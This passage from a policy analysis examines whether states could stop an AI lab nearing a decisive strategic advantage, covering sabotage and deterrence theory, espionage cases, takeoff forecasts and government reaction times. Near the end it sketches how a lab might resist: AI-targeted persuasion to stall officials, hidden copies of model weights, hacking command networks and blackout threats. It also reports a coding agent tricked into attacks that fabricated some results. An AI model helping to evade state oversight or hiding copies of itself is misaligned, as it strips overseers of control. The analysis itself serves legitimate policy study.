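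It is harder to say which government would see more of its labs' work. Beijing has Party branches inside companies and intelligence officers who can legally demand the companies' help. Washington had no such network in 2026, but American labs volunteered what they knew about encryption, and outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The Cairo Review argues that Washington risks intervening late and improvising in a crisis, while Beijing risks gradually steering its firms too heavily and driving away talent. That comparison assumes Chinese supervision already covers the labs' most advanced work, but the September investigation gives some reason to doubt this.

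Outsiders can verify very little about how China's party-state controls private AI firms. Laws, fines and some shareholdings are public, so the 1% stake in ByteDance's subsidiary and the penalty for Ant are well established. Almost everything known about travel limits at DeepSeek, or about officials in its offices, comes from anonymous sources whom foreign news organizations quote and other outlets repeat. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told AFP that the outside world would learn how China applies its exit rules only "after there are cases of implementation" (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). If Chinese officials quietly took charge of a training run, or failed to notice one, foreign governments might not find out for months.

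## Rival states: deterrence theory and the record of espionage and sabotage

A foreign government cannot order an American lab to stop, so if it feared that the lab was nearing a decisive strategic advantage, it would have to spy, bargain, threaten or attack. The best-known theory of what it would do is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They predict that states will sabotage any rival project that seems likely to end in dominance, and that fear of sabotage will discourage states from starting such projects.

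### Why a state would strike early

A state that alone had superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage. Its rivals could not rely on a promise of restraint, because nobody could enforce it afterward. They would also be in danger if the state lost control of its AI. They would therefore want to stop the project whether or not they expected it to succeed, and they would have the means, since frontier AI depends on huge data centers that are hard to hide or bury.

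Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses. A state would begin with espionage, then covertly sabotage training runs, then launch open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centers or the power plants that supply them. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an assessment from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adds steps that include hiring criminals to cut cables, assassinating leading researchers and, at the top, launching nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure.

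A simple game with invented numbers shows when an attack would make sense. Suppose that the rival state would lose 100 units if the leading project achieved domination, and that the project has a 50% chance of achieving it if left alone. Sabotage would stop the project 60% of the time, but the rival would lose 20 units in the conflict that followed. If the rival does nothing, it loses 50 units on average. If it attacks, the chance of domination falls to 20%, so it loses an average of 20 units from the remaining risk plus 20 from the conflict. The total of 40 is less than 50, so the rival attacks.

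Suppose also that the leading state would gain 80 from dominance and lose 30 in a conflict.

| | Rival leaves the project alone | Rival sabotages the project |
|---|---|---|
| Leading state races | Leader +40, rival −50 | Leader −14, rival −40 |
| Leading state holds back | Leader 0, rival 0 | Leader −30, rival −20 |

Deterrence is supposed to work because the leader can foresee that racing will provoke sabotage and leave it with a payoff of −14, so it holds back and gets 0. But if the conflict reduced the leader's payoff by only 10, racing would yield +6 even with the sabotage, and the threat would fail.

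The rival is better off sabotaging the project if the chance of domination, times the chance that sabotage works, times the loss from domination, is greater than the loss from the conflict. It therefore has to see enough of the project to judge the chance of domination, and be able to destroy enough of it to matter. If it put either chance at only 20%, it would do better to wait.

Under the same formula, a state might act before it was sure of the danger. Early on, the chance of domination might be 40% and the chance of successful sabotage 70%, so an attack would spare the rival an expected loss of 28 while causing it a loss of 20. Later, the chance of domination might have risen to 90%, but the leader's AI might be guarding the project so well that sabotage worked only 20% of the time. An attack would then spare the rival an expected loss of only 18. A rival that reasoned this way would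 strike at the earlier date, even though the project would probably not have led to domination.

Nuclear deterrence rewards patience, because each side can retaliate after a first strike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as a threshold, the smallest prize that would justify a nuclear first strike:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is the cost of the attack itself. If I is 10 and D is 1,000, the prize must be worth about 122 to justify a strike that works 90% of the time, and 9,100 to justify one that works 10% of the time. In the paper's model of an AI race, the loser has no second strike because the winner dominates every domain. If the winner fails to control its AI, the loser is ruined too. Waiting is therefore unsafe, and the danger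 doesn't make anyone more patient.

### What a rival can see and destroy

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published in AI Frontiers, argues that states would find it much harder to follow a rival's progress than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes the related point that governments can count missiles and planes but not AI capability, which tests measure imprecisely. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it would win a war.

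Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology even when little is at stake, and that states could add inspections later. This is a good answer for large construction projects. Satellites and power bills can reveal roughly how much computing power a lab has, but not whether its chips are serving customers or designing the next model. Even American officials know how the chips are used mainly because the labs tell them.

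Barnett and Scher point out that MAIM also requires a project to be secure enough to keep its model from terrorists, yet open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage it. Delaney's list of measures that a supporter of MAIM might recommend accordingly includes not aiming for the highest level of cybersecurity. A lab-led exit needs that highest level, because a stolen model would end the lab's lead.

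RAND's Michael Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that sabotaging data centers would not stop the progress that comes from better algorithms and hardware. If labs learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missile threats alone, which the paper considers dangerously unstable.

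Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the supply chain for AI chips is fragile, that most labs are poorly protected, and that defending everything would take so much time and effort that the leader would become less competitive. Both sides are partly right, because they have different goals in mind. Permanently stopping a country's AI development would require destroying many sites and preventing their reconstruction, but ruining one lab's plan would take much less. A lab with a six-month lead would lose it if sabotage spoiled a single long training run or disabled its main cluster for six months.

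### Unclear red lines and the risk of war

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that AI development has no red line as clear as a nuclear attack. A leading state could add computing power gradually and never give its rivals an obvious moment to act.

Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems design their successors with no human researchers involved. They also think a vague line can deter. American generals have never specified which cyberattack on the power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit. Another critic, David Abecassis, objected that a recursion might last only days or weeks, too short for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections put it at months to years.

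By late 2026 the proposed line had become hard to apply. AI already did much of the leading labs' work, but people were still involved. Hendrycks and Khoja explicitly exclude AI-assisted research of this kind, so a lab could come very close to the line and still truthfully deny having crossed it. To tell whether it had, a rival would have to know how much the remaining people contributed, which may be unclear even inside the lab.

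Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM would commit both sides to starting a war over ambiguous evidence. Each would study the other's AI programs with near-paranoid intensity, and the result "could be a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He also thinks the threat would probably fail to deter, since a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could prevent the attack. His RAND colleague Iskander Rehman and others noted that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. In the game above, this is the case in which the leader loses little from the conflict and races anyway.

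Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They want states to discuss the escalation ladder in advance, so that an attack near the bottom serves as a warning. They also argue that a state that ignored warnings would reveal its intentions and have to spend heavily on protection that slowed its research. Their argument is persuasive for a slow race in which both governments keep talking, but less so for a takeoff of a few months, when a government might escalate to missile strikes before it had finished interpreting the warnings.

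Delaney puts rough probabilities on the theory, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival:

- a 70% chance that China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence;
- a 60% chance that, if so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months;
- a 60% chance that, if both of these hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war.

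The product of these probabilities is about 25%, which Delaney takes as the chance that MAIM describes what will happen. But by Delaney's definitions, the first two steps alone imply a 42% chance of a six-month delay. That delay would ruin a lab with a lead of a few months, whether or not Washington backed down afterward. These figures are one analyst's guesses, but they suggest that sabotage threatens a lab's plan more than MAIM's weakness as a deterrence system would imply.

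Mazarr expects superintelligence to come gradually and unevenly, with no single moment that gives anyone complete dominance. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs, while dispersing and protecting their own. Another RAND paper, Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), also recommends making the AI industry more resilient. Better protection would make a preventive attack less tempting, but it would also make a lab-led exit easier, because foreign governments could no longer stop the lab by force. The acceleration of 2026 makes Mazarr's view of takeoff harder to hold, although fast research alone does not prove that one lab could dominate the world.

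### A national project as a provocation

If the US government took over the leading labs to keep their models safe from China, the takeover might alarm China more than the labs had. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for a national project is self-defeating. Supporters of such a project assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this. If they are right, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence and have good reason to attack it.

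Katzke and Futerman find only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not realize how important superintelligence is, but then the United States would not need to race. It might deceive them about its progress, but that would be hard because the project would use so much power and so many chips and people. Or its rivals might be so close behind that they expected to win, but then the United States would have no lead to spend on safety.

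If rivals can steal the project's research, it helps them keep up. Preventing theft, however, gives them more reason to use force, and a single guarded site is easier to attack than several scattered ones.

They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should therefore hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that the other will too. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium.

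The result depends heavily on the low payoff for racing alone. If a government valued winning alone at 9 instead of 2, it would need to be more than 50% confident in the other side. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests that he would choose a number much closer to 9.

A private lab avoids some of this provocation at first. Several companies that compete for customers look less threatening than a secret government program, even if one of them has the same model. That difference would shrink as officials moved into the lab, so the measures Leopold Aschenbrenner recommends against foreign spies could also prompt a foreign attack.

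### Osirak, Stuxnet and an attack that never came

Israel's campaign against Iraq's Osirak reactor roughly followed MAIM's escalation ladder. In April 1979 saboteurs blew up reactor parts in a French warehouse, and in June 1980 someone killed an Egyptian physicist who worked for the Iraqi program. Many historians attribute both acts to Israel. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor. Israel attacked before Iraq loaded the fuel, partly because bombing a working reactor could have spread radiation over Baghdad. It therefore had to act well before Iraq could have built a nuclear weapon.

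Israel's 1981 raid destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, but it also led Saddam Hussein to start a larger and more secret nuclear weapons program, according to Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who studied Iraqi sources. She found that the earlier program had been drifting. The new one was still unfinished when the Gulf War began ten years later. Even a temporary setback might ruin an AI lab with a six-month lead, but the precedent is discouraging for a rival state because the next project would be harder to find.

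In 2009 and 2010, Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The machines seemed to be failing by themselves, and Iranian engineers did not know why. An AI lab might likewise fail to recognize that a training run had been sabotaged, since training runs often fail for ordinary reasons. Iran replaced the centrifuges within months and went on to install many more. The worm also spread to computers around the world, which is how outsiders discovered it.

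In both cases a nuclear-armed state attacked a country without nuclear weapons. Both are also cases where a state chose to act, so we can't learn from them how often states hold back. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities and sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action. They decided against it, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. The United States accepted that a hostile state would get the most powerful weapon of the time, even though it could still have attacked with little fear of Chinese nuclear retaliation. A Chinese attack on American data centers would carry a far greater risk.

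### Theft and copying

There are far more recorded cases of espionage against AI companies than of sabotage. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from staff discussions, but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. OpenAI told its employees but not the FBI, because it believed the hacker had no ties to a foreign government. *The New York Times* made the theft public more than a year later.

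Insiders can take more. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. He began copying in May 2022, and Google took until the end of 2023 to discover it, a delay of more than a year and a half that might be longer than a lab-led exit would take.

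Neither thief took the weights of a frontier model, but a government that had copied some would have good reason to keep quiet. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reported that no AI company then met even the third of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Only the fourth and fifth are meant to stop capable states. That assessment is more than two years old, but keeping such states out is hard enough that a lab would be unwise to assume it had succeeded.

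A rival can also learn from a model without breaking in. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model huge numbers of questions and trains a weaker model on the answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Distillation costs far less than original research and helps followers stay close, but it works only on models that outsiders can use. If a lab kept its best model internal, rivals could not copy it this way and would need spies or stolen weights to keep up.

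AI is reducing the human labor that espionage requires. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tricked Anthropic's coding agent into attacking about 30 organizations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, though only a few of the break-ins succeeded and people had to check the agent's output because it fabricated some results. The group misused a lab's product rather than stealing from the lab, but a state could use the same methods against AI companies. The leading lab would have the best AI for defending itself, so its security advantage might grow with its lead.

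### Attacks on data centers in 2026

Data centers became military targets in 2026. In March Amazon reported that drones had hit two of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks came during Iran's retaliation for American and Israeli strikes and disrupted cloud services in the region.

The attacks show that a state can disable a large commercial data center with fairly cheap weapons, but they are weak evidence for MAIM. Iran was already at war, the sites served ordinary cloud customers, and nothing suggests that Iran was trying to stop a company from building superintelligence. The Gulf is also within easy range of Iranian drones, whereas China would have to reach across the Pacific to hit a data center in Texas. Sabotage by local agents or over a network would be much more practical for China.

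### Does a private owner change the choice?

The MAIM proposal deals mainly with states, and Delaney treats each country as a single decision-maker. Delaney acknowledges that this fits China better than the United States, where private companies make many of the key decisions. The simplification hides a problem with deterrence. In the game above, the leading state compares its gain from racing with its loss in a conflict. A company's managers would receive much of the gain, while most of the loss would fall on the public, so they might race when a government would hold back.

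A rival state could try to bargain with the company by offering money, or by asking for a share in the benefits, an inspection or a promise to stop at a certain level of capability. But American export controls could prevent the company from giving a Chinese buyer anything useful. Beijing would most want a promise that the US government wouldn't seize or use the model, and the company couldn't make that promise.

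Pressure on Washington is more promising. A foreign government could threaten sabotage unless the United States restrained the lab, and offer to limit its own labs in return. Delaney thinks a China worried enough to attack would probably accept limits on itself too, which would make it easier for the United States to agree. Delaney also expects Chinese sabotage to draw the US government further into managing AI. Even without an attack, a foreign threat could end a lab's independence by giving American officials an urgent reason to take control.

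The rival might instead assume that the company and its government act as one. American labs sell to the Pentagon and let the National Security Agency examine their models, and the June export order showed that officials could cut off foreigners within hours. A Chinese analyst would probably be right to conclude that Washington would end up with any decisive model, but could still badly misjudge the lab's present intentions. A lab that secretly paused to make its AI safe would look to Beijing much like one preparing to use a new weapon.

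Private ownership may make less escalatory attacks, such as covert sabotage, more tempting to rival states. When North Korean hackers wrecked computers at Sony Pictures in 2014, the United States responded publicly with sanctions. An attacker might expect a similarly mild response to covert sabotage of a company, and a much harsher one to an attack on a military laboratory. This would hold only while the US government regarded the lab as an ordinary business.

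Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging the leaders in AI or stealing their models. China has a reason to wait because it can hope to catch up. Russia has a large nuclear arsenal and little prospect of winning the race, so it would lose less than China by disrupting the race.

### Allies and middle powers

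Most governments have no frontier lab and no realistic way to attack one. Woodward and Rogoyski call them "dependent states" because they rely on models from the United States and China, which together control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI. In June 2026, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's two newest models without warning. The French president said European governments could not build on models that someone else might switch off overnight.

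Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that many countries could respond by training their own frontier models, since the cost of training grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. They suggest that countries negotiate guaranteed access, run open-weight models on domestic computers, pool resources with neighbors, retain skilled people, and maintain basic cybersecurity. They compare the situation to satellite navigation. Europe, though allied with the United States, built its own system, Galileo, because Washington could deny it GPS in a crisis.

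Open-weight models are a useful but limited substitute for the leading American models. British and American government testers ran Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. A country that lost access to American models could keep its offices and factories running with Kimi K3, but it would still be far behind a lab that had a decisive advantage.

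Among US allies, the Netherlands and Taiwan could slow the supply of new hardware. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. But a lab close to a decisive advantage would already have the chips it needed, and Washington would press both governments hard not to interfere.

Belfield proposed that the United States and its allies train frontier models together in a public-private partnership, with access to advanced chips as an incentive to join. Allies would then learn of a breakthrough from the inside and have some say over its use. But Belfield expected such institutions to take years or decades to build, and the June order moved away from this kind of cooperation by treating citizens of allied countries like any other foreigners. If an American lab neared a decisive advantage soon, allied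 governments would probably try to persuade Washington, and might not learn of the lab's progress until Washington or the lab chose to tell them.

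## Whether governments can act before a lab does

Every government that fears a lab has the same problem of timing. At some point it could notice that the lab is close to a decisive strategic advantage. At some later point the lab can act irreversibly, for example by disabling all its competitors or by hiding copies of its AI where no police force can reach them. The time between these two points is the government's window. A simple model compares it with the government's reaction time:

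reaction time = noticing + verifying + deciding + finding authority + acting

The lab is free to carry out its plan only if the window is shorter than the reaction time.

The window for government action has no clear start or end. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes the date when someone builds a particular kind of AI from the "Point of No Return", after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. The window closes at the point of no return, but people might not recognize that point until after it has passed.

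### How long a takeoff might last

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* sorts takeoffs by their length. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, long enough to create new institutions. A moderate one lasts months or years, so governments would have to rely on existing laws and agencies. A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, and might be over before anyone outside the project noticed anything odd. Bostrom found a transition of days or weeks plausible, but *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) forecasts a slower one, based on recent evidence about machine learning.

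In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked whether progress would keep accelerating once AI did all the work of AI research, or slow down as the easy improvements ran out. They compared how fast AI software had been improving with how fast the research effort behind it had been growing, and concluded that acceleration was more likely. If progress did accelerate, AI could become dramatically better within months without any new chips.

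Davidson and Houlden start their simulation when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. The result depends on three numbers. One is the immediate speed-up in software progress, which they put between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. Another is how much AI software could still improve before it reached physical or mathematical limits, which they put at 6 to 16 factors of ten. The last is r, which measures how well research effort pays off. It determines whether progress keeps accelerating after the initial jump:

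time for the next doubling of software = time for the last doubling × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here p lies between 0 and 1 and is lower if extra researchers get in one another's way. If p is 1 and r is 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before, and after ten doublings the next takes about a third as long as the first. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer and progress slows. Davidson and Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, so they cannot rule out either outcome.

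| Progress at the recent pace | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | About 60% | About 40% |
| 10 years or more | About 20% | About 10% |

In one back-of-the-envelope model, *AI 2027* fits about ten years of progress into 13 months, and there is about a 20% chance that a real takeoff would be faster. The modelers put little faith in the exact figures. The model also assumes that nobody pauses to check whether the AI is safe. A lab following a plan like Plan C would pause, which would give the government more time than the model implies.

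*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) reaches a similar result using estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed at that level and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. The paper's 22 authors include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Eth and Davidson are also authors, so the paper is not an independent check on their work.

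The main objection is that AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates whether extra researchers can replace extra chips, and gets opposite answers from two models. In one, a lab with many more researchers can make do with the chips it has. In the other, useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, so more researchers achieve almost nothing without more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that a few research tasks that only people can do might also hold up progress. Training runs are another limit. Chan and colleagues note that they can take three months or more, though labs can also improve a model they have already trained.

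Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would improve algorithms more than tenfold. If they are right, the window might last many years. On the other estimates, it would more likely last between several months and a few years, a range Bostrom calls a moderate takeoff.

### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project drastically shortened its AI timelines on 10 November, mainly because of a report on Anthropic in which METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the company's twofold acceleration to AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speedup by November was less than 4% under even their most aggressive model.

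The forecasts are mainly for a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Different forecasting methods give different dates for it.

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, matched to the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| A straight-line projection of AI's skill at choosing research | July or September 2027 |
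| The trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI does | Late 2027 |
| The trend in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

Everyone in the group now thinks this AI will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, so they expect the gap between the two to be fairly short, quite possibly months. In February, before this update, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At that pace, takeoff would move from late 2027 to mid-2029.

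METR's evidence is weaker than these precise dates suggest. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. Outsiders also cannot easily check the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

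Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people have overreacted. Anthropic probably gave its researchers more chips for experiments as they became more productive, and doubling the growth in those chips could by itself speed up progress by about 24%. Tadepalli also doubts informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said AI made them up to 12 times as fast. Even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. In an OpenAI survey, the median researcher would give up only 40% of the team's headcount, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3. That is far below seven, though the survey leaves out some of AI's benefit because it compared the newest AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than with no AI.

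Tadepalli's point about Google DeepMind matters more for decisive advantage. DeepMind had seemed to be falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic, but its newest models have largely caught up. If stronger internal AI already helped a leading lab keep widening its lead, catching up should have been very hard. DeepMind may still trail on unreleased models, though, which outsiders can't compare.

Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would not rely on any plan that needs more time than that. Earlier in 2026, Patel expected superintelligence to take most of a decade, but now expects it by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). These commentators all read the same METR report, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond it. The forecasts show that informed people think the window could open within months. It may already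 be partly open, since any official can read that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

### Reaction time measured in progress

The US government's record in 2026 provides three lags: 3 days for the export order against Anthropic, up to 30 for a model review, and 120 for the Super Intelligence Force's planning. What these lags cost depends on how fast the lab is moving:

research done during the lag = length of the lag × speed-up

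If AI makes research ten times faster, the three lags are worth about 30, 300 and 1,200 days of research at the old pace.

| Lag | Research twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Fifty times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export order, 3 days | 6 days | 30 days | 150 days |
| Model review, 30 days | 60 days | 300 days | 1,500 days |
| Task force, 120 days | 240 days | 1,200 days | 6,000 days |

These figures overstate how much the AI itself would improve. Davidson and Houlden attribute about half of recent AI progress to better software and half to more chips, and faster research directly speeds up only the software. If the number of chips kept growing at its usual rate, research ten times as fast would make overall progress about 5.5 times as fast, so a 120-day lag would allow about 660 days of progress at the recent pace.

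To compare these lags with the window for action, we also need to know how far the lab still has to go. Davidson and Houlden estimate that an AI vastly better than any human at AI research is about six years' worth of ordinary progress beyond full automation of that research. Suppose such an AI would let the lab act irreversibly. If officials noticed the lab when it first automated its research, it would still have about six years' worth of progress to make. If it hid its work for a while, less would remain when they noticed. This table shows how long the window would last at different speeds of overall progress.

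| Progress left when officials could first notice | Twice the old pace | Ten times | Fifty times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 3 years | 219 days | 44 days |
| 2 years | 1 year | 73 days | 15 days |
| 6 months | 91 days | 18 days | 4 days |

An order issued in 3 days would beat the lab in all nine cases. A 30-day review before the order would bring the total to 33 days, which is fast enough in six cases. Spending another 120 days on policy would bring it to 153 days, which is fast enough in only three. Starting earlier can matter as much as moving faster. At ten times the old pace, the 153-day process is fast enough if the lab has six years of progress left when the process starts, but 80 days too slow if it has two.

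None of these totals includes the time needed to notice a secret model. The three days were counted from a public release, and a supplier helped by reporting the flaw. If officials took 60 days to notice a secret project, even the three-day order would come too late in four of the nine cases. Verification could also take much longer than 30 days. METR's team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, with the company's cooperation, and still produced a wide range of estimates. Eleven weeks is longer than the entire 73-day window at ten times the old pace.

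A lab's pace would also change along the way. If it started at twice the old pace and doubled every three months, the lab would make 42 months of progress at the old pace in nine months, 24 of them in the last three. If a government hesitated for a month, the lab would make two months of progress in that time at the start but eight near the end.

How long governments have to act also depends on the lab's plan. They would have the most time if the lab needed physical weapons, which take time and factories to build, and the least if it needed only software, for example to hack rivals' data centers.

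### Ways to gain time

Governments would have more time to act if labs had to wait before using a new model for research. Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate a delay of about four months for superintelligence. The effect is modest because researchers would continue to use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The paper estimates that Anthropic's 14-day wait would add 37 days, which is about enough time for one model review.

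Governments could also react faster by doing some of the work in advance. If a task force finishes its 120 days of work before the crisis, that delay disappears. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing early because an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking. They would require labs to report how much of their research AI does and how fast it is improving. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, describes in *Import AI 473* a RAND strategy that includes "break-glass plans" for crises and better ways to see what the leading labs have. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that preparing a response is easier than predicting the crisis, but finds that nobody has systematically worked out which capabilities governments would need across a wide range of AI scenarios.

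### Stopping a lab and running one

A government can stop a lab without understanding its work. It can order the managers to switch off the computers, or have the power company cut their electricity. The June order led Anthropic to withdraw two models overnight, and cutting off an internal model need not take longer if officials know which data centers run it.

The government would need far longer to take over the project and continue it. It would have to install managers, give them access to the code, persuade researchers to stay, and decide what the AI should do next. If AI did most of the research, officials would need fewer researchers, but they would have to trust an AI whose training and instructions came from the managers they had just replaced. No government has tried this, so any estimate is a guess, but months seem more likely than weeks.

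Officials might therefore stop the lab first and negotiate afterward, as they did with Fable 5. This works for a while, but an American government that expects China to catch up within 6 to 12 months would not want its best lab idle for long. The government could use up much of the national lead learning how to run the project. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a less disruptive route, in which a government project uses so much of the available computing power that nobody else can train a frontier model. That would take even longer to set up.

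Stopping a lab also gets harder once it has trained a dangerous model. Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, small enough for an ordinary portable drive. Anyone with a copy could run the model elsewhere, and nobody could prove that every copy was gone. Barnett therefore thinks governments have to prevent the training of models that can automate AI research. By that standard, they would have to act well before the lab can overpower anyone.

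A fugitive team with a copy of the AI and a small cluster, however, could run only a few instances of it. Chan and colleagues estimate that one frontier company's computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, once AI matches those researchers and costs about as much to run as it does today. Seizing the data centers would therefore greatly slow the lab even if a copy escaped. How much depends on the same dispute over how far clever AI can make up for a lack of chips. If research needs large experiments, the takeoff is slower and losing the chips nearly ends it. Seizure does less if AI can make do with few chips, and the takeoff is also faster in that case.

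### Enforcing an order against a lab that is ahead

If the order arrives in time but the lab refuses to obey, the state's first advantage is physical control. Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers, which need electricity, cooling and maintenance by people who can be imprisoned. Police can arrest the managers at home, the company's bank can freeze its accounts, and its cloud provider can lock it out. To resist, the managers would need engineers, guards and technicians who were all willing to commit serious crimes at the same time. However capable the AI, one person with access to the power supply could end the attempt by shutting it off.

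The strongest argument that the lab could prevail is that it would stall the government before any fight began, and it would only need to delay the police for a few weeks. Its managers could keep officials talking, using AI to find each official's doubts and the argument most likely to work. Chan and colleagues list such targeted persuasion as one way privileged access to AI could threaten institutions. Officials would also depend on the lab's staff to tell them which computers mattered and whether a shutdown had worked. By then the government might rely on the lab's models for its own planning and cyberdefense, so cutting off the lab would weaken the government too. If the AI could hack better than anyone, it could disrupt the networks officials use to give orders, or the managers could threaten a blackout.

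A government could probably act first for most of the period in which a lab is nearing decisive advantage. If the lab has automated its research but has no working means of coercion, a determined government could close it in a day. To prevent that, the lab would need a capability it could rely on the first time, because a realistic test against the power grid or a military network would give the lab away. Its managers would be risking prison on an untested weapon, and their own AI might refuse to help them. But the government's advantage shrinks as the lab's AI improves, and officials could not tell by how much. Officials who believed that the lab might be able to black out the country could well choose to bargain, even if the managers were bluffing.

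Facilitators of the wargames also found state policy reactive and slow. The greater danger is therefore that nobody would send the police until the lab had the means to make credible threats, rather than that the police would fail.

### A lab that asks the state in

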